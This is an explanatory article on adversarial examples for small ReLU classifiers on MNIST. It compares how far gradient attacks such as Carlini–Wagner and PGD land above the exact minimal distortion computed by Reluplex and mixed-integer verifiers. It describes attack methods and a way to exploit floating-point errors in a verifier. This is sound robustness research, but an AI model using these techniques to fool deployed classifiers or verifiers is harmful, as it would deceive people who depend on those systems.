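# How close gradient attacks get to the exact minimal adversarial distortion on small neural networks

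## What is the minimal adversarial distortion, and why can an attack only overestimate it?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. Much of the research is on image classification, where the alteration is a small change to the pixels, often too small to see, that makes the classifier assign the image to the wrong class. An attack is a program that produces such changes. The most widely used attacks use gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to each pixel, to decide how to shift the pixels.

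The exact minimal distortion for a given network and image is the smallest distance from that image to any valid image that the network classifies differently. An attack returns an adversarial example that may not be the closest one, so the distance to it (the attack distance) can equal or exceed the minimum but never fall below it. On large networks the size of the overestimate is unknown because exact methods do not scale to them, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes. On small networks we can measure the overestimate by finding the minimum with a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists.

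### The exact problem

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state the problem as an optimisation:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') \neq \lambda(x), \quad x' \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the original image with $m$ pixels, $x'$ the altered one, $f_i(x')$ the network's score for class $i$, $\lambda(x)$ the true label and $d$ a measure of distance. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Without it, the search also covers points with pixel values outside this range, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. Two distances for the same network are therefore comparable only if both were computed under this condition.

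Tjeng and colleagues measure the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network gives anything other than the true label. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, replace the true label with the label the network gives the original image, and call the result the decision boundary distance. The two distances are equal when the network classifies the original image correctly. When it misclassifies the image, Tjeng and colleagues' distance is zero, but the decision boundary distance is positive.

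Both versions are untargeted, meaning that the network can assign the altered image to any other class. A targeted version uses the nearest image that the network assigns to one chosen class, such as an altered 4 that it classifies as a 9. With ten classes, each correctly classified image has nine targeted minima, and the untargeted minimum is the smallest of them.

The distance $d$ is nearly always one of three norms of the difference $\delta = x' - x$. The two right-hand columns give the distance for two simple changes to a 784-pixel image.

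| Norm | Formula | One pixel changed by 0.5 | Every pixel changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.5 | 7.84 |
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| L∞ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The single altered pixel is by far the smaller change under L1 but fifty times the larger under L∞. So each norm has its own minimum and usually its own nearest adversarial example, and minimising L1 tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels. Distances in the two norms are also on different scales. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) points out that an L1 distance of 5, spread evenly over such an image, is about 0.006 per pixel. An L∞ distance of 0.05 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.05.

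### MNIST and small ReLU networks

Most of the exact comparisons use MNIST, a set of greyscale scans of handwritten digits in ten classes, from 0 to 9. Each scan is 28 pixels by 28, or 784 pixels in total. Image files ordinarily store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the scale from 0 to 1 one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The optimisation above ignores this and treats pixels as continuous. Attacks mostly do the same, although Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounded their adversarial images to whole grey levels and, if an image was no longer adversarial after rounding, changed single pixels until it was.

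The networks are ReLU networks. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result $z$ through the rectified linear unit, $\max(z, 0)$: a negative sum becomes zero and a positive one goes through unchanged. There is no other non-linear operation. The scores that come out of the last layer, one per class, are the logits, and the largest logit decides the class. (Many networks then turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which leaves their order as it was.)

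These networks are small by modern standards. One of Marro and Lombardi's has 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and 10 outputs, for a total of 79,510 parameters. With ordinary training, it classifies 95.87% of the test digits correctly. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a network with three layers of 24 hidden neurons each and about 20,000 weights, which reaches 97% accuracy.

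For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function of the pixels. The space of images therefore divides into flat-sided regions, one for each pattern that occurs. Finding the nearest misclassified point within one region is routine, but 100 ReLUs allow up to $2^{100}$ patterns, and the nearest adversarial example may lie in any of the regions.

### Upper bounds and the overestimate

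An attack can err only by overestimating the minimal distortion. The exact minimal distortion is the smallest distance from the original input to any adversarial example, and an attack finds one such example, so its distance can't be below the minimum. This holds regardless of how the attack works or how good its gradients are. Even a random perturbation that happens to change the class gives a valid upper bound, though a poor one.

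If an attack finds no adversarial example within a distance of 0.1, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one, so a lower bound on the minimal distortion needs a proof.

The overestimate expresses the gap in per cent:

$$\text{overestimate} = \left(\frac{\text{attack distance}}{\text{exact minimal distortion}} - 1\right) \times 100$$

Carlini and colleagues report an average L∞ attack distance of 0.042 for one group of test cases and an average exact distance of 0.038, so the average attack distance is 10.5% too high. Because this figure compares two averages, images with small distances have little effect on it, and it can differ considerably from the average of the individual overestimates. Suppose the exact distances for two images are 0.01 and 0.09, and the attack finds 0.02 and 0.09. The individual overestimates are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, while the ratio of the averages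 gives 10%.

### How the attacks work

The attack behind the 0.042 is Carlini and Wagner's. The hard part of the exact problem is the condition that the class must change, which gradient descent cannot handle directly. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty and minimise a sum:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

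$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $t$ is the target class. The penalty $g$ is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's, or zero if none does. To keep the pixels valid, the L2 version writes each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$. It also squares the distance term.

The result then depends on the constant $c$. If $c$ is too small, the search stays near the original image and finds no adversarial example. If it is too large, the first steps mostly reduce the penalty, and the result ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but did worse. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ that still yields an adversarial example. In their comparison of penalty functions, they used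 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 descent steps in each. Choosing the smallest working $c$ came within 5% of optimal in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, but "optimal" there means the best result over all the values of $c$ they tried, so these figures don't measure how close the attack came to the exact minimum.

The L∞ attack needs a further adjustment because the gradient of a maximum depends only on the most altered pixel. Gradient descent reduces the change to that pixel while the change to another grows, then oscillates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and lower $\tau$ by a tenth each time the search brings all the changes below it.

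Projected gradient descent (PGD) answers a different question. It takes a perturbation budget ε, the largest distortion allowed, and tries to make the network err within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update for L∞:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

$L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, for a network with parameters $\theta$ and true label $y$. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and on images it also keeps values between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues run the process from many random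 starting points within the budget.

For a given budget ε, PGD either finds an adversarial example or fails to find one. To obtain a distance, Marro and Lombardi ran it with a shrinking budget, multiplying ε by 0.75 each time, and then refined the result by binary search. Suppose PGD succeeds at 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1125 but fails at 0.084. The search next tries the midpoint between 0.084 and 0.1125, keeps the half where PGD fails at the lower end and succeeds at the upper end, and repeats. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. The attack distance is the distance to the closest adversarial example found during the whole process.

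The procedure assumes that if PGD succeeds at one budget, it will also succeed at any larger one. An adversarial example within 0.09 is also within 0.1, but PGD may still fail to find one at the larger budget after succeeding at the smaller. A single failure can send the search into the wrong half of the range, though the resulting distance is still a valid upper bound.

Four other attacks recur in the comparisons. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size, to $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. The basic iterative method (BIM) runs the same loop as PGD but starts at the original image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest point where that linear approximation changes class, and repeats until the real network changes class too. It is not guaranteed to reach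 the minimum. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts at an image, often far from the original, that the network already puts in another class, and follows the decision boundary (the surface on which two classes tie) back towards the original.

### Why the size of the overestimate matters

PGD also drives the best-known defence. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, solves a min–max problem:

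$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the change to each training image that increases the loss most, where $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. The outer minimization finds network parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly during training, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. The loss that training reduces is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and a network could in principle reach a low training loss merely by becoming hard for PGD to attack.

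Judging defences by attacks is difficult in general because an attack alone can't show whether a defence has increased the exact distance or only made the attack overestimate it by more. For example, an undefended network might have an exact distance of 0.045 and an attack distance of 0.05, and a defence might raise the attack distance to 0.20. The decision boundary may have moved away, so that the exact distance is now 0.18 and the overestimate is still 11%. Or the boundary may not have moved, in which case the exact distance is still 0.045 and the overestimate has grown to 344%.

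The second case happened with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced the drop to the distilled network's logits, which were roughly a hundred times as large as before. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient, stored in 32 bits, rounded to zero. In a companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they changed a standard attack to shrink the inputs to the softmax again, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their own attack, which works on the logits, succeeded every time. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, its average L∞ distance was 0.18 on the distilled network and 0.16 on the ordinary one. An upper bound on the minimal distortion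 is enough to refute a claim of robustness, so the 0.18 result refuted the claim for defensive distillation.

Distillation was not an isolated case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obstructing gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on obstructing gradients. Some results are warning signs, such as an attack without access to gradients doing better than one with access, but *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls telling real robustness from mere difficulty of attack "nontrivial".

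Attacks can also overestimate the minimal distortion when a defence is sound. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues measured a median L2 distance of 3.24 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.15 with their own. The exact median is unknown, but it cannot exceed 1.15, so the Carlini–Wagner result was at least 2.8 times the true median.

Marro and Lombardi remark that an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would serve many purposes as well as an exact method, because one could correct for the error. An error that varies is worse because it can reverse the ranking of two networks. If the exact distance is 0.10 for one network and 0.11 for another, and the attack overestimates the first by 20% and the second by 5%, its estimates are 0.120 and about 0.116, so the less robust network appears more robust.

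## How is the exact minimum computed, and how exact is it?

A ReLU network has a huge number of linear regions. Exact methods prove that most of them can't contain the nearest adversarial example and search for the minimum only in the few that remain. We can show how this works by solving a network with one input by hand.

### An example with one input

Suppose a classifier takes a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 and chooses between two classes. Its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, is

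$$m(x) = 1.8 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3 - x)$$

The network misclassifies $x$ when $m(x) \le 0$. At the original input, $x = 0.4$, the margin is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0 = 1, so the network classifies it correctly.

On this range ReLU(x) is always on and simply equals $x$. ReLU(0.3 − x) is on below 0.3 and off above it, which leaves two cases:

- With ReLU(0.3 − x) off, the margin is $1.8 - 2x$. It reaches zero at $x = 0.9$, a distance of 0.5 from the original input.
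- With ReLU(0.3 − x) on, the margin is $1.8 - 2x - 8(0.3 - x) = 6x - 0.6$. It reaches zero at $x = 0.1$, a distance of 0.3.

The exact minimal distortion is the smaller of the two distances, 0.3. (An attack that follows the gradient from 0.4 moves right, where the margin falls, and ends at 0.9, which is 67% too far.)

Solving every case and keeping the best answer works here, but even a network with 100 ReLUs has far too many cases.

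### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids most of these cases. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. In a search for an adversarial example within a distance δ, the conditions are the network's equations, the limit δ on the change to each pixel, and the requirement that a wrong class gets the highest score. If some input meets all of these conditions, it is an adversarial example and Reluplex returns it. Otherwise, no adversarial example exists within δ.

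The name Reluplex combines ReLU with simplex, the standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, a lower and an upper bound on each, and a table of linear equations that connect them. When a value lies outside its bounds, the algorithm moves it back inside and adjusts the variables that depend on it. Sometimes it must first rearrange the equations, a step called a pivot. It stops when every value is within its bounds, or when one is outside and no other variable can change within its own bounds to correct it. The second case proves that the problem has no solution.

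Simplex can't handle ReLUs because they are not linear. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input (a weighted sum) and one for its output, and lets the pair temporarily violate the rule that the output is max(input, 0). It then repairs such pairs one at a time, much as simplex repairs values that are out of bounds. It splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and one with it off only after repairing the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs whose output always equals its input. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5, and Reluplex reaches the answer 0.5 without splitting.

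Each split also narrows the bounds on other variables. Once the lower bound on the sum entering a ReLU rises above zero, that ReLU must be on, and the solver can skip the case where it is off. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to check experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs in these networks often settled all the others.

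They also gave eight simple queries on two of the networks to several solvers, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Of the four general-purpose SMT solvers, two answered two queries each and two answered none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer problems, answered the three queries on which it needed no case splits within a second each and ran out of time on the other five.

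Reluplex answers yes or no for one distance, so finding the minimum takes a series of queries. Carlini and colleagues bracket the minimum between two numbers. The upper one, $\delta_{max}$, is the distance to the nearest adversarial example known so far and starts at the Carlini–Wagner attack distance. The lower one, $\delta_{min}$, is the largest distance within which Reluplex has proved that there is no adversarial example, and it starts at zero. The next query tests a distance between them, and its answer moves one of the two. In the one-input example, starting from the adversarial example at 0.9, the search could begin like this:

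| Distance tested | Allowed inputs | Result | Minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.65 | No adversarial example | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.025 to 0.775 | Adversarial example at 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | Adversarial example at 0.1 | 0.25 and 0.3 |
| 0.275 | 0.125 to 0.675 | No adversarial example | 0.275 and 0.3 |

Carlini and colleagues stop when the two limits are within 0.001 of each other, which takes five more queries. Each query is slow, so they start from an attack's result, which narrows the initial gap between the limits and reduces the number of queries. If Reluplex times out, they record the last $\delta_{max}$, which is then only an upper bound on the minimum.

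The original Reluplex program could measure distance only in L∞, where the limit is simply a pair of bounds on each pixel. L1 requires absolute values, which are not linear. Carlini and colleagues noticed that a ReLU can express them:

$$|x| = \max(x, -x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - x$$

For $x = 3$ this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for $x = -3$ it gives 0 + 3 = 3. The solver did not have to be changed, but the encoding adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 on MNIST, to a network with only 72 hidden neurons. L1 distances are also larger, so the search takes longer to reach the same precision. Narrowing a bracket of 7.5 to below 0.001 takes 13 halvings, while a bracket of 0.06 takes 6.

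### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues instead write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. That quantity can be the distance itself, so the solver can find the minimum in a single run.

Let $z$ be the sum that enters a ReLU and $y$ the value that leaves it, and suppose that $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Tjeng and colleagues describe the ReLU with four inequalities and one binary variable $a$:

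$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

When $a = 0$, the third inequality forces $y$ to zero, and the second then requires $z \le 0$, so the ReLU is off. When $a = 1$, the fourth inequality becomes $y \le z$, which together with the second gives $y = z$, as when the ReLU is on. In each case the other upper limit on $y$ has no effect, because $l$ and $u$ are valid bounds.

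The distance needs no binary variables in any of the three norms:

- For L∞, the program minimises a single variable $\epsilon$ that must be at least $x'_j - x_j$ and at least $x_j - x'_j$ for every pixel $j$.
- For L1, each pixel has its own variable $\delta_j$ with the same two conditions, and the program minimises their sum.
- For L2, it minimises the sum of the squares $(x'_j - x_j)^2$. This is no longer linear, so it requires a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs.

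Requiring the class to change means comparing a logit with the largest of several others. Tjeng and colleagues encode that maximum in a similar way, with one binary variable for each class that could have the largest logit.

A MILP solver first lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an ordinary linear program that is quick to solve. This relaxation only adds possibilities, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If some $a$ comes out as a fraction, the solver branches. It solves the relaxed problem once with that $a$ fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then handles any other fractional variables the same way. It can drop a branch once the branch's lower bound exceeds the distance to an adversarial example it has already found.

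In the one-input example, $z = 0.3 - x$ lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The relaxation allows $y$ to be as large as $0.3(1 - x)$. At the original input, $x = 0.4$, this upper limit is 0.18, although the true value of $y$ is 0. With $y = 0.18$ the margin appears to be −0.44, as if the network already misclassified the input. The relaxed minimum is therefore 0, which gives no information. Branching on $a$ produces the two cases solved by hand, 0.5 and 0.3.

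Tighter bounds make the relaxation more useful. Suppose we only need to know whether an adversarial example exists within a distance of 0.25, so that $x$ lies between 0.15 and 0.65 and $z$ between −0.35 and 0.15. The relaxation then limits $y$ to at most $0.3(0.65 - x)$, which keeps the margin at or above 0.3 and rules out an adversarial example without branching. For a distance of 0.1 or less, $x$ never falls below 0.3, so the ReLU is always off and needs no binary variable.

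Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into computing $l$ and $u$ before the main search starts. The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contributions of a neuron's inputs to get $l$ and the largest to get $u$. It gives the best possible bounds for the first hidden layer, because the pixels can vary independently. In later layers the bounds become too wide, because the method assumes that all neurons in the previous layer can reach their extremes at the same time. Solving a linear program for each bound gives tighter results but takes longer.

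Their solution, progressive bounds tightening, uses interval arithmetic first and then linear programming only for ReLUs that could still be either on or off. If interval arithmetic shows that $z$ is never positive, the ReLU is always off and a tighter bound is unnecessary. On one MNIST network, this cut the average time spent on bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image.

Two other choices affected solve time much more on that network. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 58 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over all valid images instead of only those within the budget. It took 4,598 seconds when they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a symmetric pair $-M$ and $M$, as several earlier MILP verifiers had done. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi, the solver that failed on most queries in Katz and colleagues' trial, so the formulation may explain much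 of the difference between the two papers' results, although the networks and queries also differed.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier finds minimal L∞ distortions on small MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) rather than running it themselves. Those times were measured on a single processor core, while Tjeng and colleagues used a machine with eight virtual processors. Even perfect use of all eight would account for less than one order of magnitude, so most of the speed-up probably comes from the method.

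### Why unstable ReLUs determine the cost

A ReLU is unstable if it can be on for some of the inputs considered and off for others. Only unstable ReLUs need a binary variable, so a large network can be easier to verify than a small one if it has fewer of them. Tjeng and colleagues checked five MNIST networks for adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 0.1. In the table, "certified" means training minimised a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. "Classes ruled out" is the average number of wrong classes, out of nine, that the bounds alone eliminated.

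| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Classes ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500, certified | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |

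The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 546 unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long as the one with 121. The network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest. Its true average would be even higher, because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images.

Solving time depends on more than the number of unstable ReLUs, because an unstable ReLU adds to it only if the relaxation does not settle the answer. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An average of 1,906 ReLUs were unstable, but verification took only 15 seconds per image. The bounds ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong classes, and for at least half the images the solver finished without branching.

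These times are for a fixed budget. In a search for the minimum, the distance to cover isn't known in advance, and a wider range of inputs makes more ReLUs unstable. A good attack helps here too. The minimum can't exceed the attack distance, so the bounds only have to hold for images within that distance.

Newer complete verifiers still split on individual neurons. Beta-CROWN, for example, combines these splits with bounds that it propagates through the network layer by layer (cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026). The comparisons with attacks on MNIST mostly use Reluplex and MILP solvers.

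Incomplete verifiers save time by never splitting, but they compute only a proven lower bound on the minimal distortion. Weng and colleagues' fastest methods are more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but their bounds are loose. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons, one of the methods gives an average L∞ bound of 0.031, while the exact average from Reluplex is 0.078. Compared with that bound, an attack that always found the exact minimum might appear to overestimate it by 151%. Measuring an overestimate of a few per cent therefore requires a complete verifier.

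### Hardness results

As far as anyone knows, better engineering can't make the exact computation fast in every case. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

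Marro and Lombardi show that the result also holds for deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given L∞ distance, and they extend it to other norms and to targeted attacks. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. Finding an adversarial example for such a network amounts to finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

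The minimal L1 distortion is hard even to approximate. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for every ReLU network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem applies to both upper and lower bounds, because multiplying or dividing by the factor converts one into the other.

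The proof translates another hard problem, set cover, into a neural network. Set cover asks for the smallest number of sets, chosen from a given collection, that together contain all of $n$ elements. In a simplified version of the proof, where every input is 0 or 1, each set becomes an input $u_j$ and each element a hidden neuron:

$$v_i = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_{j:\, i \in S_j} u_j\Big), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i - n + 1\Big)$$

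Setting $u_j$ to 1 means choosing the set $S_j$. The neuron $v_i$ is 1 if at least one chosen set contains element $i$, and 0 otherwise. The output is positive only if all $n$ of these neurons are 1, which means the chosen sets cover every element. If the original input is all zeros, the L1 distance to the nearest input with a positive output is the size of the smallest cover. An algorithm that approximates the minimal distortion well would therefore approximate set cover equally well, which earlier work showed no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless P = NP.

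Both hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use specially constructed networks. Marro and Lombardi note that they chose theirs without considering how likely such networks are in practice. The theorem of Weng and colleagues concerns large $n$, so it sets no particular limit for a network with 72 neurons. Gradient attacks may come very close to the minimum on trained networks, but a fast attack with a useful guarantee for all networks is unlikely.

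### How exact is "exact"?

Carlini and colleagues' exact values can be up to 0.001 larger than the true minimum. Their search stops when the lower and upper limits on the minimum are within 0.001 of each other, and they report the upper limit, which is the distance to a known adversarial example. This tolerance is deliberate and is the largest known source of error in their values.

For the test cases with an average exact L∞ distance of 0.038, the stopping rule's tolerance of 0.001 is about 2.6% of that average. If the true average were 0.037, the attack's overestimate would rise from 10.5% to 13.5%. The stopping rule can therefore make the attack look slightly better than it is, but never worse. The effect is negligible for L1, where average distances in the same study range from 1.7 to 8.1.

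A MILP solver minimises the distance directly, so it doesn't need a stopping rule of this kind. However, it treats a condition as satisfied when the violation is within a small tolerance. Suppose a solver accepts $a = 0.00001$ as zero. In the one-input example, the inequality $y \le 0.3a$ then lets $y$ rise to 0.000003 when the ReLU should be off. This changes the margin by about 0.00002 and leaves the minimum at 0.3.

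Suppose the upper bound were 10,000 instead of 0.3, and the lower bound were similarly loose. The same tolerance would let $y$ rise to 0.1 while the ReLU was treated as off. The margin would then appear to reach zero at $x = 0.5$, and the solver would report a minimum of 0.1, a third of the true value. Tight bounds therefore improve accuracy as well as speed. This error is easy to catch because the solver returns the supposed adversarial example. Running the network on 0.5 gives a margin of 0.8, so the input is not adversarial.

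An incorrect proof that no adversarial example exists is harder to detect because there is no example to check. Rounding can cause such errors. Computers normally store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of a calculation therefore depends on the number format and the order of the operations. Two programs that run the same network can produce slightly different logits, and both can differ from the logits defined by the verifier's equations, which assume no rounding.

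A verifier is sound if every network it declares robust around an input really is. The Reluplex algorithm is sound in theory, but Katz and colleagues' program uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, the program measures the accumulated rounding error and, if it exceeds 0.000001, recomputes its equations from the original ones. Most runs needed this at most twice. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness. Carlini and colleagues used the same prototype to find the examples they call provably minimal, so the same limitation applies to those examples.

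In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tried to make MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues released, fail. They used adversarial training to train a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and chose 32 images from each dataset that MIPVerify had classified as robust. They then darkened each image until a further reduction in brightness of less than one ten-millionth would have changed MIPVerify's result. Finally, they used MIPVerify to find the image within the perturbation budget that came closest to changing the class, and made tiny random changes to it until the real network misclassified it.

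They repeated this for five ways of running the networks on ordinary processors and graphics cards, for a total of 320 cases. They found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out in 82 of them. The success rate was 10% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. The implementation with the largest rounding errors was a fast method for computing convolutions, and half of the attempts against it succeeded. In many of the failed cases, the verifier ran out of time before finding a suitable starting image.

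The count of 82 shows that the verifier is unsound, but gives little information about the size of its errors. Jia and Rinard chose the brightness so that the minimal distortion computed by MIPVerify would exceed the budget by less than 0.0000001. An adversarial example just inside the budget therefore reveals an error of about that size, which is about 0.0003% of a distance of 0.038. The result neither demonstrates nor rules out larger errors.

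The differences in the logits support the same conclusion. The hardest case in which Jia and Rinard succeeded started with a margin of 0.00032. In the one-input example, the margin near 0.1 changes by 6 for each unit of distance. At that rate, an error of 0.00032 would move the decision boundary by about 0.00005, a twentieth of the precision at which Carlini and colleagues stopped.

Attacks provide another check, since an attack that found an adversarial example closer than the "exact" minimum would reveal an error in the verifier. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their verifier on the same test images, and on every network the verifier found an adversarial example for each image on which PGD had succeeded. If the verifier had often missed adversarial examples by a wide margin, PGD would probably have found some of them.

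Larger errors are possible on unusual networks. Jia and Rinard mention earlier reports that both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned invalid numbers on networks with many of their weights removed. They also built a network whose two class scores differ by only 0.0000001, so rounding alone decides the outcome, and used it to get a wrong result from an incomplete verifier. Multiplying the final scores by ten million makes them look normal but enlarges the rounding errors by the same factor. This matters to anyone who has to accept a network from an untrusted source. In the comparisons with attacks, the researchers generally trained the networks by standard methods and had no reason to choose images for which a verifier's result was borderline, so rounding should matter far less than the 0.001 at which Carlini and colleagues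 stopped their search.

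## How far above the minimum does the Carlini–Wagner attack land?

In L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack finds distortions roughly 4% to 19% above the exact minimum on normally trained MNIST networks with 20 to 72 hidden neurons. These figures compare averages over many images, and the gap can be much larger on single images. The evidence comes from two studies covering three networks. Neither study gives a usable figure for L1 or exact distances in L2, the norm for which Carlini and Wagner originally built the attack.

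### The comparison with Reluplex

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*), compared attacks with the exact minimum on their fully connected network, which has three hidden layers of 24 neurons. They arbitrarily picked ten MNIST test images and targeted each image's nine wrong classes, for a total of 90 cases. In each case, the Carlini–Wagner attack first produced an adversarial example of the target class, and Reluplex then searched for the nearest one. They ran all 90 cases in both L∞ and L1, then repeated them on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

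Most of the searches on the normally trained network did not finish. *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017), the first version of Tjeng and colleagues' paper, reports that Katz put the median solve time at two to three days. For searches that timed out, the averages below use the last upper bound on the minimum.

| Norm | Cases | Average attack distance | Average distance after the search | Average improvement |
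|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 38 that finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| L∞ | All 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| L1 | 6 that finished | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| L1 | All 90 | 7.55 | 7.49 | 3.3% |

Only the rows for finished cases compare the attack with the exact minimum. In L∞, the attack's average distortion and the average minimum differ by 0.004, or about one grey level out of 255. Carlini and colleagues call such results near-optimal.

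The six finished L1 cases are too few to support a conclusion, and Carlini and colleagues set them aside. The two average distances, 1.94 and 1.73, differ by about 12%, yet the average improvement is 34.9%. In so small a group, one or two cases with a small distance and a very large relative gap could produce that discrepancy.

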